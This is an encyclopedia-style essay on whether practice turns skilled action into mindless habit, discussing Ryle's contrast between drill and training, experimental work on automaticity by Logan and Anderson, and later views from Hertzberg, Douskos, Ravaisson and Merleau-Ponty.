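# Skills and habits: does automatic practice keep or remove the intelligence of an action?

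## Skill, habit and what practice does to an action

A skill is a learned ability to achieve a kind of goal, such as playing the piano or getting a car through traffic, and people have it to a greater or lesser degree. A habit is a learned tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as reaching for the light switch on entering a dark room. Both usually come from practice, which tends to make an action fast, easy and automatic. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a skill is then simply a well-trained habit, and whether an action that has become automatic is still intelligent.

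Driving is a useful case because people call it both a skill and a habit. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, describe the everyday distinction as one between taking the same route to work each morning, which is a habit, and driving the car, which is a skill. The distinction works for the route, but less well for a single turn at a junction the driver has passed a thousand times. The driver turns without thinking because the junction is familiar, but also turns well, going a little slower in the wet and a little wider when there is a cyclist on the inside.

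William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, did not try to separate skill from habit. He called living creatures "bundles of habits", and as Du and colleagues point out, his examples of habit included walking, swimming and playing the piano, which most people would now call skills. In 1899 he guessed that at least ninety-nine hundredths of human activity is "purely automatic and habitual", a passage that Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) quote in *Introduction*, at the start of a journal issue on habitual action. James also knew that habit can lead to mistakes even when each step is performed competently, and described an absent-minded person who went upstairs to dress for dinner but took off one garment after another and got into bed.

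### Two questions and four positions

The question of whether skills are a kind of habit is easily confused with the question of whether automatisation removes an action's intelligence. Automatisation is the process by which practice makes an action, or part of it, automatic. An action is intelligent, in the sense used here, when it fits the agent's goals and circumstances through the agent's own capacity to get things right. A lucky shot at goal may achieve what the player wants, but not through any such capacity.

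Deciding whether skills are habits does not settle whether skilled action is intelligent. Someone who thinks skills are habits may conclude that an experienced driver no longer acts intelligently, or that habits are more intelligent than people usually think. Someone who thinks skills and habits differ in kind may still worry that a skill can become mere routine after enough years.

Four positions dominate the debate. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that skills and habits differ in kind, because skills are intelligent capacities and habits come from mindless drill. Several later philosophers, some drawing on John Dewey or Maurice Merleau-Ponty, hold that skills are habits and that habits can be intelligent. Intellectualists hold that skilled action owes its intelligence to knowledge of facts, which the agent uses in acting. This is mainly a view about where the intelligence comes from, and it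 is compatible with many views of habit. Finally, some psychologists and philosophers treat a skill as a mixture, in which practice automates some parts and leaves others under the agent's control.

### Two senses of "habit"

Part of the disagreement is about what "habit" means. Bermúdez and Felletti start from the broad sense, in which habits are dispositions to produce some well-practised behaviour in the presence of familiar cues. This leaves open how flexible the behaviour is. Their example is picking up a coffee cup, which people do out of habit, even though they reach and grip slightly differently nearly every time to suit where the cup is and how full it is.

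Many experimental psychologists, especially those who work with animals, use the word "habit" more narrowly. They call a response a habit only if it no longer depends on the agent's current goals. To check this, they make a reward unwanted and see whether the animal keeps working for it. This narrow sense is useful in the laboratory because it gives experimenters something definite to test.

The narrow sense of "habit" causes trouble when it enters the philosophical argument unnoticed. Suppose that a habit is, by definition, a response that takes no account of current goals, and that an intelligent action is one that fits the agent's goals through the agent's own capacity. Then it follows from the definitions alone, without any experiment, that habits are unintelligent and that no skill that adapts to the agent's goals can be a habit. The broad sense can also cause problems. If any practised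 response to a familiar cue counts as a habit, then almost every exercise of a skill involves habits, and the claim that skill and habit are connected becomes hard to deny and not very informative.

Even in the broad sense of "habit", a habit is a tendency and a skill is an ability, and a person can have either without the other. A strong swimmer may feel no urge to swim, while a nail-biter feels a strong urge to do something that involves little to get right. Anyone who says that skills are habits therefore has to explain how a tendency to respond could amount to an ability to succeed. From here on, "habit" has the broad sense unless otherwise stated.

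### The features of automaticity

Researchers define "automatic" in different ways. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, listed features supported by experimental evidence: automatic processing is fast, effortless, autonomous (it can start and run to its end without any intention), stereotyped, and unavailable to awareness. He also found three features listed in one well-known paper, five in another and twelve in a third. Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, cites a more recent list of eight, one of which is independence from goals. Some researchers call a process automatic only if it has every feature on the list, while others accept various combinations. Anyone who includes goal independence in the list and then calls skills automatic repeats the shortcut described above for "habit".

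Researchers test for each feature differently, which is a reason to expect that the features won't always occur together. They measure speed by timing the action, effort by whether a second task interferes with the first, autonomy by whether people begin to do something they meant not to do, and lack of awareness by what people can report. Each feature comes in degrees, and an action that scores high on one test may not score high on the others.

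Reading a familiar word is fast and nearly effortless, and it can start without any intention to read, but it still depends on attention and on the task. Experiments with the Stroop task, a standard demonstration of automatic reading, show this dependence. Subjects see colour words in coloured ink and must name the ink. They are slower when the word BLUE appears in red, apparently because they cannot help reading it. In an experiment by Kahneman and Henik that Logan describes, subjects saw two words, one coloured and one black, and named the colour of the coloured one. The word BLUE interfered much more when it was the coloured word, and so had the subject's attention, than when it was the black one. In other experiments the interference vanished when subjects treated the distracting word as a string of letters to search through. Hommel adds that the effect often shrinks or disappears when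 people answer by pressing keys instead of speaking.

Typing shows another way in which the features of automatic action can occur separately. Skilled typists are fast and do not think about individual keys, yet Logan reports that they can often stop within a keystroke of noticing an error or hearing a stop signal. He concluded that "autonomous" does not mean "uncontrolled", since an intention may still start, steer or stop a process that can run without one. Automatic actions may be a little harder to stop, but on his view this is only because they are quicker and so leave less time to stop them.

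In *On Automaticity and Control*, the philosopher Wayne Wu proposes calling actions automatic or controlled only in specific respects. On his definition, a feature of an action is automatic whenever it does not result from the agent's intending it. When someone reaches for a particular cup, they control which cup they reach for because they intended to reach for that one, but the exact rotation of their wrist is automatic because they did not intend it. The same action can therefore be both controlled and automatic. However, a great deal is automatic under this definition, including a complete beginner's wrist movements, so it does not by itself explain what practice changes.

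### Knowing that and getting better

Psychologists who study the effects of practice usually begin by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events that a person can recall and usually state, such as the year of a battle or the position of reverse gear. Procedural memory appears as improved performance, and the person need not recall the learning. According to the psychologist Eliot Smith, people can often pick up a fact from hearing it once, but they are less likely to gain a skill from one round of instruction, because a skill tends to need repeated and often laborious practice.

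Du and colleagues note that psychologists class both skills and habits under procedural memory. This similarity is real, but it does not show that skills are habits, just as a face is not a kind of date because memories of both are declarative. It also does not show that skilled performance draws on procedural memory alone. For example, a driver who knows that a car's brakes are weak when cold has learned a fact that they can tell a passenger, and they drive better for knowing it.

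### Three accounts of automatisation

The oldest of the three classic accounts is mainly descriptive. Paul Fitts proposed in 1964, and again with Michael Posner in 1967, that learners pass through three stages, which Wulf, in *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals*, lists as cognitive, associative and autonomous. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what the task requires, and performance is slow and full of errors. In the associative stage, responses become more consistent and large errors disappear. In the autonomous stage, the action is fast and accurate and takes little thought. Coker cautions against treating the boundaries as sharp, since each stage blends into the next. One person can also be at different stages for different skills; a footballer may be an expert at dribbling but a novice at heading the ball. The scheme fits most people's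 experience of learning to drive, but it does not explain how a learner moves from one stage to the next. The two accounts that follow are attempts to explain this.

In *Skill Acquisition* (1985), John Anderson argues that learners turn stated knowledge into procedures. His unit of procedural knowledge is the production, a rule that specifies what to do given a certain goal and situation. A beginner has few rules for the task and relies on declarative knowledge, such as instructions and worked examples, together with some very general rules for using it, such as "find a similar problem with a solution and copy its form". This is slow because the learner has to keep going back to the instructions. A process Anderson calls knowledge compilation then collapses the steps that led to a solution into one or two new rules that produce the same result directly.

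Anderson's main illustration is a student learning the programming language LISP. After about five hours of practice with ready-made functions, she had to write her own function to return the first item of a list. She had a template and an example, a function for converting Fahrenheit to centigrade, and she copied their form piece by piece. The example had brackets around one part, so she wrongly put brackets there too and needed several attempts to fix the error. More than half of the students who did the same exercise with a computer tutor made the same mistake. The next exercise, returning the second item of a list, was slightly harder, but the tutored students typed the outline of the definition in a median of 96 seconds, down from 237, and the median number of errors in it fell from two to none. Anderson argues that they improved because they now had a rule for writing the outline and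 no longer needed to consult the example.

Compilation makes knowledge less flexible. Anderson says a person can put one declarative fact to many uses, whereas a compiled rule serves only the use that gave rise to it. In one experiment, subjects practised working out pairs of LISP functions. Some pairs came up three times as often as others, though each single function came up equally often overall. Subjects took 6.55 seconds on average for the frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds for the rare ones, so what they had learned was specific to the pair.

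Anderson (1993), *Problem Solving and Learning*, compares productions, the rules in his theory, to the stimulus-response bonds of older learning theories, in which a stimulus simply sets off a movement. Unlike those bonds, his productions typically include a goal in their conditions. A driver with the rule "if the goal is to stop and the car is moving, press the brake" will not press it whenever the car is moving. So compilation can make an action quick and narrow without making it insensitive to what the agent wants, and a rule of this kind would not be a habit in the narrow sense.

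Logan proposed a simpler account, in which people begin with a general method, or algorithm, that is good enough to do the task. Every time they attend to an item and respond, they store a separate memory of that occasion, including their goal and their response. When they attend to the same item again, they retrieve those memories while the algorithm runs, and whichever process finishes first supplies the response. Logan's model is children's arithmetic, where a child starts by counting on fingers and ends by remembering that five and three make eight, rather than by counting extremely fast. For Logan, performance is automatic when it rests on this kind of memory retrieval, and novices are limited by a lack of knowledge rather than a shortage of attention.

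### The power law and the race

The strongest quantitative evidence about practice is the shape of the speed-up. In tasks from cigar rolling to proving theorems in geometry, people gain a lot of speed early on and less and less afterwards. Logan writes the relation as a power law:

T = a + bN^(−c)

Here T is the time the task takes on trial N, a is the minimum time, which practice cannot reduce (one still has to see the stimulus and move a finger), b is the time practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. If a = 300 ms, b = 1000 ms and c = 0.5, the time above the minimum is b divided by the square root of the trial number. The task then takes 300 + 1000 = 1300 ms on trial 1, 300 + 500 = 800 ms on trial 4, and 300 + 100 = 400 ms on trial 100. The learner saves 500 ms between trials 1 and 4 but needs 96 more trials to save another 400 ms. Continuing to trial 10,000 would save only 90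 ms more.

Logan's race produces a curve like this although no single memory ever gets faster. Suppose that a stored memory takes between 400 and 800 ms to come back, with every time in that range equally likely. One memory alone takes 600 ms on average. If three such memories race, the fastest takes 500 ms on average. With seven it takes 450 ms, and with fifteen it takes 425 ms. Each added memory raises the chance that at least one comes back quickly. But the shorter the fastest time already is, the less likely a new memory is to beat it, so the gains get smaller.

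For some spreads of retrieval times the result is an exact power law. Let the chance that a single memory has not yet come back at time t be exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the typical time and k the shape of the spread. If the memories race independently, the chance that none of N has come back is this quantity multiplied by itself N times, which is exp(−N(t/s)^k). That is the original formula with s·N^(−1/k) in place of s. Every retrieval time has shrunk in proportion to N^(−1/k), so c = 1/k, and k = 2 gives the value of 0.5 in the worked example. Since the whole spread shrinks by one factor, the standard deviation of the times must fall with the same exponent as their average. Logan gave a proof for a broad class of distributions, and pointed out that no other theory of skill had made this prediction about the standard deviation. (The algorithm is also in the race, which distorts the early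 part of the curve a little. In his simulations memory was winning about four races in five by the sixteenth encounter with an item.)

Logan then looked for the pattern in people. In one task subjects judged whether strings of letters were English words, and in another they checked sums such as A + 2 = C, where the number says how many letters to count forward. The averages and standard deviations of their response times fell together in both tasks, much as he had predicted. The alphabet sums also show that the subjects had learned the answers rather than become much better at counting. At first each extra step of counting typically added 400 to 500 ms. After twelve sessions, in which subjects saw every sum 72 times, the size of the number made almost no difference. When the experimenters switched them to letters from the other half of the alphabet, the subjects could still count, but each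 step again added about 400 ms.

The fit was poor only for sums with the number 5, where the curve had a break at about the twenty-fourth encounter, after which people learned faster. Several subjects said they had deliberately set out to memorise the 5s because those were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered G + 5 = L by his own initials. So one of the clearest laboratory cases of automatisation included some deliberate thinking partway through.

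Later work has challenged the theory. Rickard, using similar made-up arithmetic, found that learners relied entirely on memory by about their sixtieth encounter with each problem. He also found that the power law did not fit the data as a whole, though it did fit the trials on which people calculated and the trials on which they remembered when these were analysed separately. Rickard concluded that the results did not support Logan's account. Later evidence has supported the shift from calculating to remembering better than it has supported the details of the race. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) counted the advantage people show on repeated problems among the most compelling evidence for the shift. Logan thought people probably learn in more than one way, and did not offer his theory as a replacement for Anderson's in tasks where people learn general procedures.

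### Speed and flexibility

Falling response times are weak evidence about the processes that produce them. Besides the race model, Logan describes theories on which learners sample methods until they find the fastest, build up larger and larger chunks, or strengthen connections in a network, all of which yield a power law. Tenison, in *Phases of Learning*, notes that theorists still disagree about how much practice changes the processes people use and how much it makes the same processes more efficient. The problem gets worse as people get faster, because quick processes are hard to tell apart by timing. For this reason, Tenison and Anderson, in *From computation to automization*, used magnetic recordings of brain activity while people solved repeated arithmetic problems.

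The curve is even weaker evidence about whether the action remains flexible. Suppose two people's times on the alphabet sums fall from 1300 ms to 400 ms along the same path, and an experimenter then asks them for the letter before the correct answer. One might switch at once while the other keeps blurting out the old answers. Logan's theory is compatible with either outcome, because he holds that people can reject a remembered answer and go back to the algorithm, but may be slow to do so when they remember the answer before the algorithm produces one. To find out whether a practised action is still flexible, an experimenter has to change the goal, the situation or the required response and watch what the person does.

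## Ryle's view: habits come from drill, skills from training

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, came to the subject of practice by arguing against the belief that an intelligent action gets its intelligence from a separate, earlier act of thinking in the agent's head. He attacked this belief in a 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society in London, published as *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Having rejected this belief, he needed another way to explain how an intelligent action differs from one that a person does just as well from routine. He looked for the difference in the contrast between skill and habit.

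### Meeting a standard and applying it

Ryle thought that acting intelligently takes more than doing something well. A clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either intelligent. He wrote that "to be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," meaning that the agent is trying to get things right, and so is ready to notice and correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples.

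The difference between a habit and a skill may not show in a single action. Ryle imagines two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other by working it out. He also describes a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. The audience admires the tumble itself, not a hidden performance behind it. The clown's skill is a disposition, or a set of dispositions, to act in certain ways in certain conditions, much as brittleness is a disposition to break. A camera cannot record the skill, but only because a disposition is not an event.

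Claims about dispositions can be tested because they imply what would happen in other circumstances. If someone tells both boys that their answer is wrong, the boy who worked it out can check it, but the other may only be able to repeat it.

### Drill and training

Ryle agreed that skills and habits are both "second natures", or acquired dispositions, but he denied that every second nature is a habit. In a habit, each performance is a replica of the ones before it, while in a skill, earlier performances modify later ones. Adults walk on pavements without minding their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind does mind his. He is ready for emergencies and tests his footing, and if a new trick works, he keeps using it and tries to improve it. Ryle says he is walking and at the same time teaching himself to walk in those conditions.

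Ryle linked this difference to two ways of teaching. Drill imposes repetition, as when a recruit learns to slope arms or a child learns the alphabet. It is complete when the pupil can do the task "in his sleep". Training includes plenty of drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. Soldiers learn marksmanship and map-reading through training, and nobody expects them to read maps in their sleep. In the address Ryle added that the recruit, unlike the seal, becomes a judge of his own performance. He also noted in brackets that "naturally skills contain habits".

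Ryle's claim that in a skill earlier performances modify later ones is too loose. In Logan's alphabet sums, each encounter with a sum left a memory that helped speed up later answers, so earlier performances modified later ones even in rote learning. A seal also gets better at its tricks through drill. Ryle needs the narrower claim that in a skill the agent changes later attempts by judging earlier ones.

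It seems too strong to require that everyone who acts skillfully still be learning. Ryle wrote in 1949 that the agent who acts intelligently "is still learning", but in his earlier address he had said that saints are not still learning how to behave, and he can hardly have thought that saints act from blind habit. A cook who has made the same good omelette for twenty years may have stopped improving and still notice at once that the pan is too hot. Readiness to correct a mistake is therefore a better mark of skill than continued improvement. Whether experts need deliberate practice to stay flexible is a question for experiments.

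### One track or many

A single-track disposition shows itself in one kind of behavior, as sugar's solubility does when it dissolves. In a passage quoted in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017), Ryle held that knowing how to do something is "not a single-track disposition like a reflex or a habit". His example is the clove hitch, a sailor's knot. People who know how to tie one show it by tying it, but also by correcting their own mistakes, teaching others, and working out why a knot failed.

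Having many tracks does not by itself make a disposition intelligent. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, points out that a bank has many dispositions towards a depositor, all of which the law requires someone to spell out. Nobody could draw up such a list for wit. For Ryle, the exercises of an intelligent capacity must be open-ended, or "indefinitely heterogeneous", a phrase of his that appears in *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012).

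Ryle's description of habits as single-track fits nail-biting, but not everything people call a habit. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, notes that people speak of someone being habitually polite or generous. A polite person holds a door for one visitor and pretends not to notice another's mistake, and no list of movements would cover everything politeness may require. Ryle could reply that politeness is a skill or a trait of character rather than a habit, but he would then be making single-track behavior part of the definition of a habit, so he could not also present it as a discovery about habits.

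### The regress argument

Ryle's best-known argument is against what he called the intellectualist legend. According to this legend, a chef must recite a recipe to himself before he can cook from it, and a hero must listen to an inner moral command before he swims out to save a drowning man.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition about what to do, and considers it intelligently.
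2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. To do it intelligently, then, the agent must first consider a further proposition about what to consider, and must do that intelligently too.
4. The same is true of every earlier step, so the agent can never begin.

Since people do act intelligently, the supposition must be false. In the address, Ryle compares it to a world in which everyone lives on loans, which is impossible because someone must have money before anyone can borrow it.

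The hero needs intelligence to think of the right maxim out of thousands, and would be silly to think of a cooking recipe instead. He also needs it to fit the maxim to the case in front of him, which no general statement describes in full. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical tip he can. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which tip suits the position or how to use it. A further tip about when to use the others would not help, because he could misapply that too.

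Ryle's argument allows that a chess player may make a better move after ten minutes' thought. He denies only that all intelligence in action comes from such planning. He also does not say that skilled people can do without facts. As Bäckström and Gustafsson point out, he thought that people need some intellectual capacity to acquire all but the simplest knacks, if only to understand instructions. Many intellectualists now reply that knowledge can guide an action without the agent stopping to consider it. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, answers that this still leaves the question of whether the agent grasps and uses that knowledge properly, so the original problem returns.

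If intelligent actions don't require prior thinking, then a lack of it is not evidence that an action is unintelligent. This removes a common reason for believing that practice makes an action mindless, which is that people seldom think before doing what they have practised for years.

But the argument shows only that at some point people must be able to act well without consulting a proposition first. It does not explain what gives them this ability, or show that habits are unintelligent or even different from skills. Hertzberg accepts the regress argument and considers it deep and important, but he does not think it depends on the contrast between skill and habit. A philosopher who believes that habits are intelligent could accept all four steps and add that the regress stops at habit.

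### Thinking in the middle of a rally

Ryle's description of a boy learning chess resembles the psychologists' accounts of automatisation. The boy learns the rules by heart and at first goes over them in his head as he plays. Soon he follows them without thinking about it, and eventually he may even forget how to state them. Anderson's LISP students similarly stopped needing to consult the worked example. But the boy still applies the rules, as he shows by avoiding forbidden moves and protesting when his opponent makes one, so Ryle does not conclude that his chess has become a habit.

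In a later essay, which Bäckström and Gustafsson quote at length, Ryle discusses an expert tennis player. The player has no time to reflect during a rally, so if thinking meant reflecting, he would have to stop playing to think. Ryle says that "thinking" also has a more "hospitable" sense, in which the player is thinking because he is attending to the game and applying what he has learned to new situations. Ryle writes that "his using his wits and his playing the game are one single occupation."

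People who overlook the hospitable sense have two unattractive options. They can say that the player is not thinking at all, or they can suppose that a rapid series of unnoticed theoretical thoughts sets off each of his movements. Ryle believed we all know the second to be false. Hubert Dreyfus, whom Bäckström and Gustafsson contrast with Ryle, held that thought and judgement are no longer involved once a capacity becomes effortless.

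Ryle's evidence that the player is thinking is that even his momentary movements can be cunning or stupid. This is a good test because it does not depend on speed or effort. A lob can be ill-judged even if the player hits it in half a second without deliberating, whereas a sneeze cannot be ill-judged, even if it comes at a bad moment.

Ryle accepted that the player relies on automatisms. In the essay "Teaching and Training" he says that a teacher expects pupils to "employ [their] inculcated automatisms in higher-level tasks which are not automatic". Elsewhere he gives the example of the multiplication table. A child who can only chant it from beginning to end has barely started to learn it. The child should also be able to answer questions in any order, and to say how many toes there are in a room with six people. The child may recall automatically that six tens are sixty, but still has to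 see that this is the sum to do.

On this view, automatic parts do not make the whole action less intelligent, provided that the agent uses them with judgement. Ryle's position on the parts themselves is less clear. In the address he described automatisms as things people can do perfectly "without exercising intelligence". If a tennis player's change of grip is an automatism of this kind, it is not intelligent in itself, although the player uses it intelligently. Yet Ryle also says that the player's momentary movements can be cunning, and he does not explain how small a part of a movement can be cunning.

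### Two meanings of "automatically"

Hertzberg objects that Ryle's contrast relies on two uses of the word "automatically". People sometimes use it to explain a mistake, as when someone leaves home with a briefcase and a bag of rubbish, drops the briefcase in the bin and carries the rubbish to work. They also use it as a kind of praise, to explain why somebody is so reliable or makes something look so easy. Joe never forgets to turn off the office lights and set the burglar alarm, because he does it automatically. He might also drive through London traffic while having a deep conversation about Kant.

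Ryle says that a person who acts from blind habit acts "without having to mind what he is doing", and in the next sentence that he does not exercise care, vigilance or criticism. Hertzberg points out that not needing to take care, which is a sign of mastery, is different from failing to take care. Failing to take care is a fault, and it would be odd to accuse someone of it when the performance was spotless.

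According to Hertzberg, this leaves Ryle with a dilemma. Ryle wanted to contrast intelligent actions with actions that succeed without intelligence. If the actions he calls habitual are the careless ones that go wrong, they are the wrong actions to compare with skilled ones. If they are the ones that go right, nothing seems to be missing from them, and Ryle cannot tell them apart from skilled actions.

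Hertzberg is right that Ryle slides from one description to the other. But Ryle can answer the second half of the dilemma, because two equally successful actions can still differ in what the agent was ready to do. If a colleague is working late at the far end of the office one evening, Joe might notice her and leave the lights on, or he might turn them off and set the alarm as he does every night. On other evenings, his performance would look the same either way. The difference between not needing to take care and failing to take care shows up when something changes, and Ryle's account of dispositions allows for such tests.

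The test in this reply separates flexible performances from blind ones, but Joe's habit could turn out to be either. Even if he notices his colleague, he could still have a habit of turning off the lights. So Ryle can keep a contrast between intelligent and blind action, but it no longer puts all skills on one side and all habits on the other.

### A difference of category

Bäckström and Gustafsson defend Ryle by rejecting the natural reading of him, on which skills have one kind of history and habits another. A prodigy who could trip like the clown at the first attempt, without any training, would surely be tripping skilfully. If skill required a history of training, Ryle would have to call the prodigy's tripping automatic.

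Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Ryle was drawing a distinction between categories, meaning a difference in what it makes sense to say about a thing. We can ask the clown when he learned to trip like that, who taught him and whether it was hard. These questions make sense even if he replies that he never had to learn. They think we ask different questions about purely automatic behaviour, such as "When did this become a habit with you?" They compare this with Elizabeth Anscombe's account, on which an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask for the agent's reason, even when the answer is "for no particular reason".

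This reading deals with the prodigy, but it is circular. A seal can learn a trick in the ordinary sense, so the questions about learning must be about learning that involves judgement, and judgement is part of what the account was meant to explain. Bäckström and Gustafsson accept this circularity. They think skill, learning, judgement and intelligence are equally basic ideas that people can understand only together. They may be right, but then the reading gives little help to anyone unsure whether a particular routine involves judgement.

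Hertzberg accepts the point but answers that it distinguishes skills from literally automatic behaviour, not from habits. Ryle himself said that habitual actions are automatic only in a metaphorical sense. It makes sense to ask how someone learned a habit of the effortless kind, and one could ask Joe how he learned to handle London traffic. Even the mistake with the briefcase draws on something the person had learned, though nobody would ask where they learned to mix up a briefcase and a bag of rubbish.

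Hertzberg also considers whether Ryle could fall back on defining habits by their causal history, as links between cue and response that repetition has set up. He thinks Ryle could not accept this, because Ryle defines intelligent action by how the agent acts, and to contrast habits with it he must define them on the same basis.

The example of the driver at the familiar junction makes Hertzberg's answer more persuasive. A passenger can sensibly ask her, about the same turn, where she learned to take it so smoothly and when she got into the habit of coming this way. Skill and habit may still be different categories, but one action can belong to both.

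### Douskos: two dispositions, two kinds of automaticity

Christos Douskos offers a way to keep the contrast without sorting actions into skilled and habitual ones. In *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts* (2018), he argues that to have a habit, a person must be disposed to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, must have done it in such circumstances often enough before, and must have the disposition as a result. The circumstances are part of what the habit is, so taking the bus home from work is a different habit from taking the train. Habits therefore help explain why someone did a particular thing on a particular occasion.

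Skills usually explain how someone does something rather than why. A woman's ability to swim explains how she got across the lake this morning, but not why she went there. She can also swim in a lake that is new to her, so a skill does not depend on having done the same thing in the same circumstances before.

Douskos adds that an action is habitual only under some descriptions. John always takes the same route home from work, but he changes lanes and gears at different points each time. Taking that route is his habit, and he can exercise his driving skill on the same journey.

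If skill and habit are different dispositions, they may also be automatic in different ways. Douskos argued this in a 2019 paper, which *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) summarises. He calls habits impulsive because they settle the response in advance, so the agent needs no attention to find one. He calls skills spontaneous, meaning that the agent uses attention to find solutions in new circumstances.

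This helps with Hertzberg's examples, but Hertzberg sorts uses of "automatically" by whether they explain a success or a failure, while Douskos looks at how the action comes about. Joe's driving in heavy traffic would be spontaneous, since the gaps and cyclists differ on every journey. But setting the alarm may be just as impulsive as his mistake with the briefcase. A fixed response works well as long as the circumstances stay the same, so a good result does not show that the agent was exercising a skill.

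Douskos also rejects the assumption, common among psychologists and philosophers, that a habitual act cannot come from deliberation. John has played tennis every Sunday for years and normally just goes to the club. One Sunday a friend invites him to a birthday party, so he weighs the two and chooses tennis. His habit keeps him from thinking of the museum, which would have been the best option. Matt, who has no such habit, is invited to play, considers many other things he could do, and also chooses tennis. Both men deliberate, but habit helps to explain only John's choice. If we refuse to call John's act habitual because he deliberated, we miss this difference.

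In another of Douskos's examples, Helen always stays at the same London hotel. Her friends persuade her that others offer better value, but after thinking it over she still books the usual one, because she feels at home there. Sophie has the same habit, but this time she decides to book whatever hotel a conference organiser recommends, which happens to be her usual one. Douskos says that Helen acts out of habit and Sophie does not.

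The tennis case is stronger, because the habit affects John's choice by limiting what he considers. Douskos cites experiments on travel choices which suggest that habits narrow the options people consider. Someone could say that Helen acts because she likes the hotel, and that her habit explains only how she came to like it. Still, one good case is enough to show that a habit can produce an action through deliberation. Ryle's "pure or blind habit" is then one way habits work, and he was wrong if he took it as a model for all of them.

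### What survives of Ryle's contrast

Ryle concludes that an action can be quick, easy and done without prior thought and still be intelligent. This conclusion does not depend on his view of habit, and it survives these objections, as does the distinction between meeting a standard and applying it.

The link between drill and habits, and between training and skills, is weaker. Ryle says that training includes drill and that skills contain habits, so a drilled movement can become part of a skill. The prodigy has a skill without training. How somebody acquired a disposition is therefore only a rough guide to how flexible it is.

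Ryle's claim that habitual performances are replicas of one another is the most doubtful part of the contrast. In Bermúdez and Felletti's example, a person who picks up a coffee cup out of habit reaches for it a little differently nearly every time. Huffermann, in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, draws on research on movement control to argue that Ryle was wrong to say that habits fall short of intelligent behaviour, but right to place them on a continuum from simple dispositions to know-how. If such small adjustments show the agent's own capacity to get things right, then at least some habits are intelligent by Ryle's standard.

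## The view that skills are habits, and that habits are intelligent

Many philosophers hold that skills are habits, and that a habit can fit an action to its circumstances without help from deliberation. They think Ryle misdescribed habit when he held that each habitual performance is a replica of the one before it. Their idea predates Ryle, and its classic statement comes from a nineteenth-century French dispute about how repetition affects an action.

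### Maine de Biran and Ravaisson

Both sides of the dispute agreed on the basic facts, which they summed up in the "double law of habit": repetition weakens what people passively feel and strengthens what they actively do. In *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran*, Piazza (2025) traces the law back to the English philosopher Joseph Butler, who observed in 1736 that people who often see misfortune come to feel less pity, while people who often help others become readier to help.

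Maine de Biran, whose 1802 essay on habit won a prize from the Institut de France, thought the law had a drawback. He granted that practised movements become easy and their results precise. But he compared habitual actions to tics, which people cannot change by thinking, because "automatic action comes before, and excludes, thinking" (translation given by Sandreschi de Robertis, 2025, in *Habit and Automatism*). Someone who always goes through the same operations ends up performing them as if sleepwalking. Piazza illustrates the danger with a familiar object, which we recognise at a glance. This frees our attention for other things, but we may then fail to notice that somebody has replaced the object. Biran's remedy was to repeat on purpose everything one had previously done out of habit.

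Félix Ravaisson accepted the law in his doctoral thesis of 1838, *De l'habitude*, but drew the opposite conclusion. He first rejects two explanations of why practised movements become easy. A change in the bodily organs might explain the ease, but he thinks it could not explain why people also become inclined to make the movement. Greater attention and understanding might explain the ease too, but then it is odd that will and awareness fade as the ease increases. He concludes that habit is a spontaneous tendency that gradually takes over from the will, rather than a mechanism or a kind of reflection.

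Ravaisson then argues that this tendency is intelligent. When someone first learns a movement, they have a goal in mind and make the movement to reach it. With practice, the deliberate decision gives way to an inclination, but as far as the person can observe, the inclination still aims at the same goal. Ravaisson says that any tendency towards a goal implies intelligence. A beginner thinks of the goal as separate from the movement and still to be achieved, but in habit the thought of the goal merges with the movement.

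This argument has two weak points. A series of small changes can produce something quite different from what it began with, so the gradual passage from will to habit does not show that intelligence remains. The premise about goals is also very broad. A plant that grows towards the light has a tendency towards a goal in some sense, and Ravaisson saw a dim intelligence throughout living nature. Judging whether a pianist's practised run is more intelligent than a plant's growth requires a stricter standard.

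Ravaisson's own examples of habit also include movements that are more or less voluntary at first but degenerate into tics, and may escape the will and consciousness for good. Gaitán and Castresana (2014), in *On habit and the mind-body problem. The view of Felix Ravaisson*, therefore go too far when they say that on his account consciousness never disappears completely. They are more persuasive when they point out that habits make new intelligent actions possible. A composer, for example, relies on practised notation and practised fingers to write something original. This shows that habits are useful to intelligence, which Biran could have accepted, but it doesn't show that the habits are themselves intelligent.

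### Merleau-Ponty's organist

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who studied how people experience their own bodies, gave a better example in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). An experienced organist needs only about an hour of practice before he can perform his programme on an unfamiliar organ that has more or fewer keyboards than his own and has its stops in different places.

The example counts against two accounts of his habit. If the habit consisted of links between particular stimuli and particular movements, such as a reach of a certain length to the left for the flute stop, many of these links would be wrong on the new organ, and an hour seems too short to replace them one by one. If it consisted of knowledge of where everything is, the organist would have to memorise a new plan of the instrument and consult it as he played, and Merleau-Ponty thought that he does not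 do this in that hour. Instead he sits on the bench, works the pedals, pulls out the stops, and gets the measure of the instrument with his body. The movements he rehearses are explorations, and Brettworks' *Merleau-Ponty On The Organist* (2015) explains that they also reveal habits of his that may or may not suit the new instrument. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a habit is a bodily grasp of how to get something done, rather than a piece of knowledge or an automatism.

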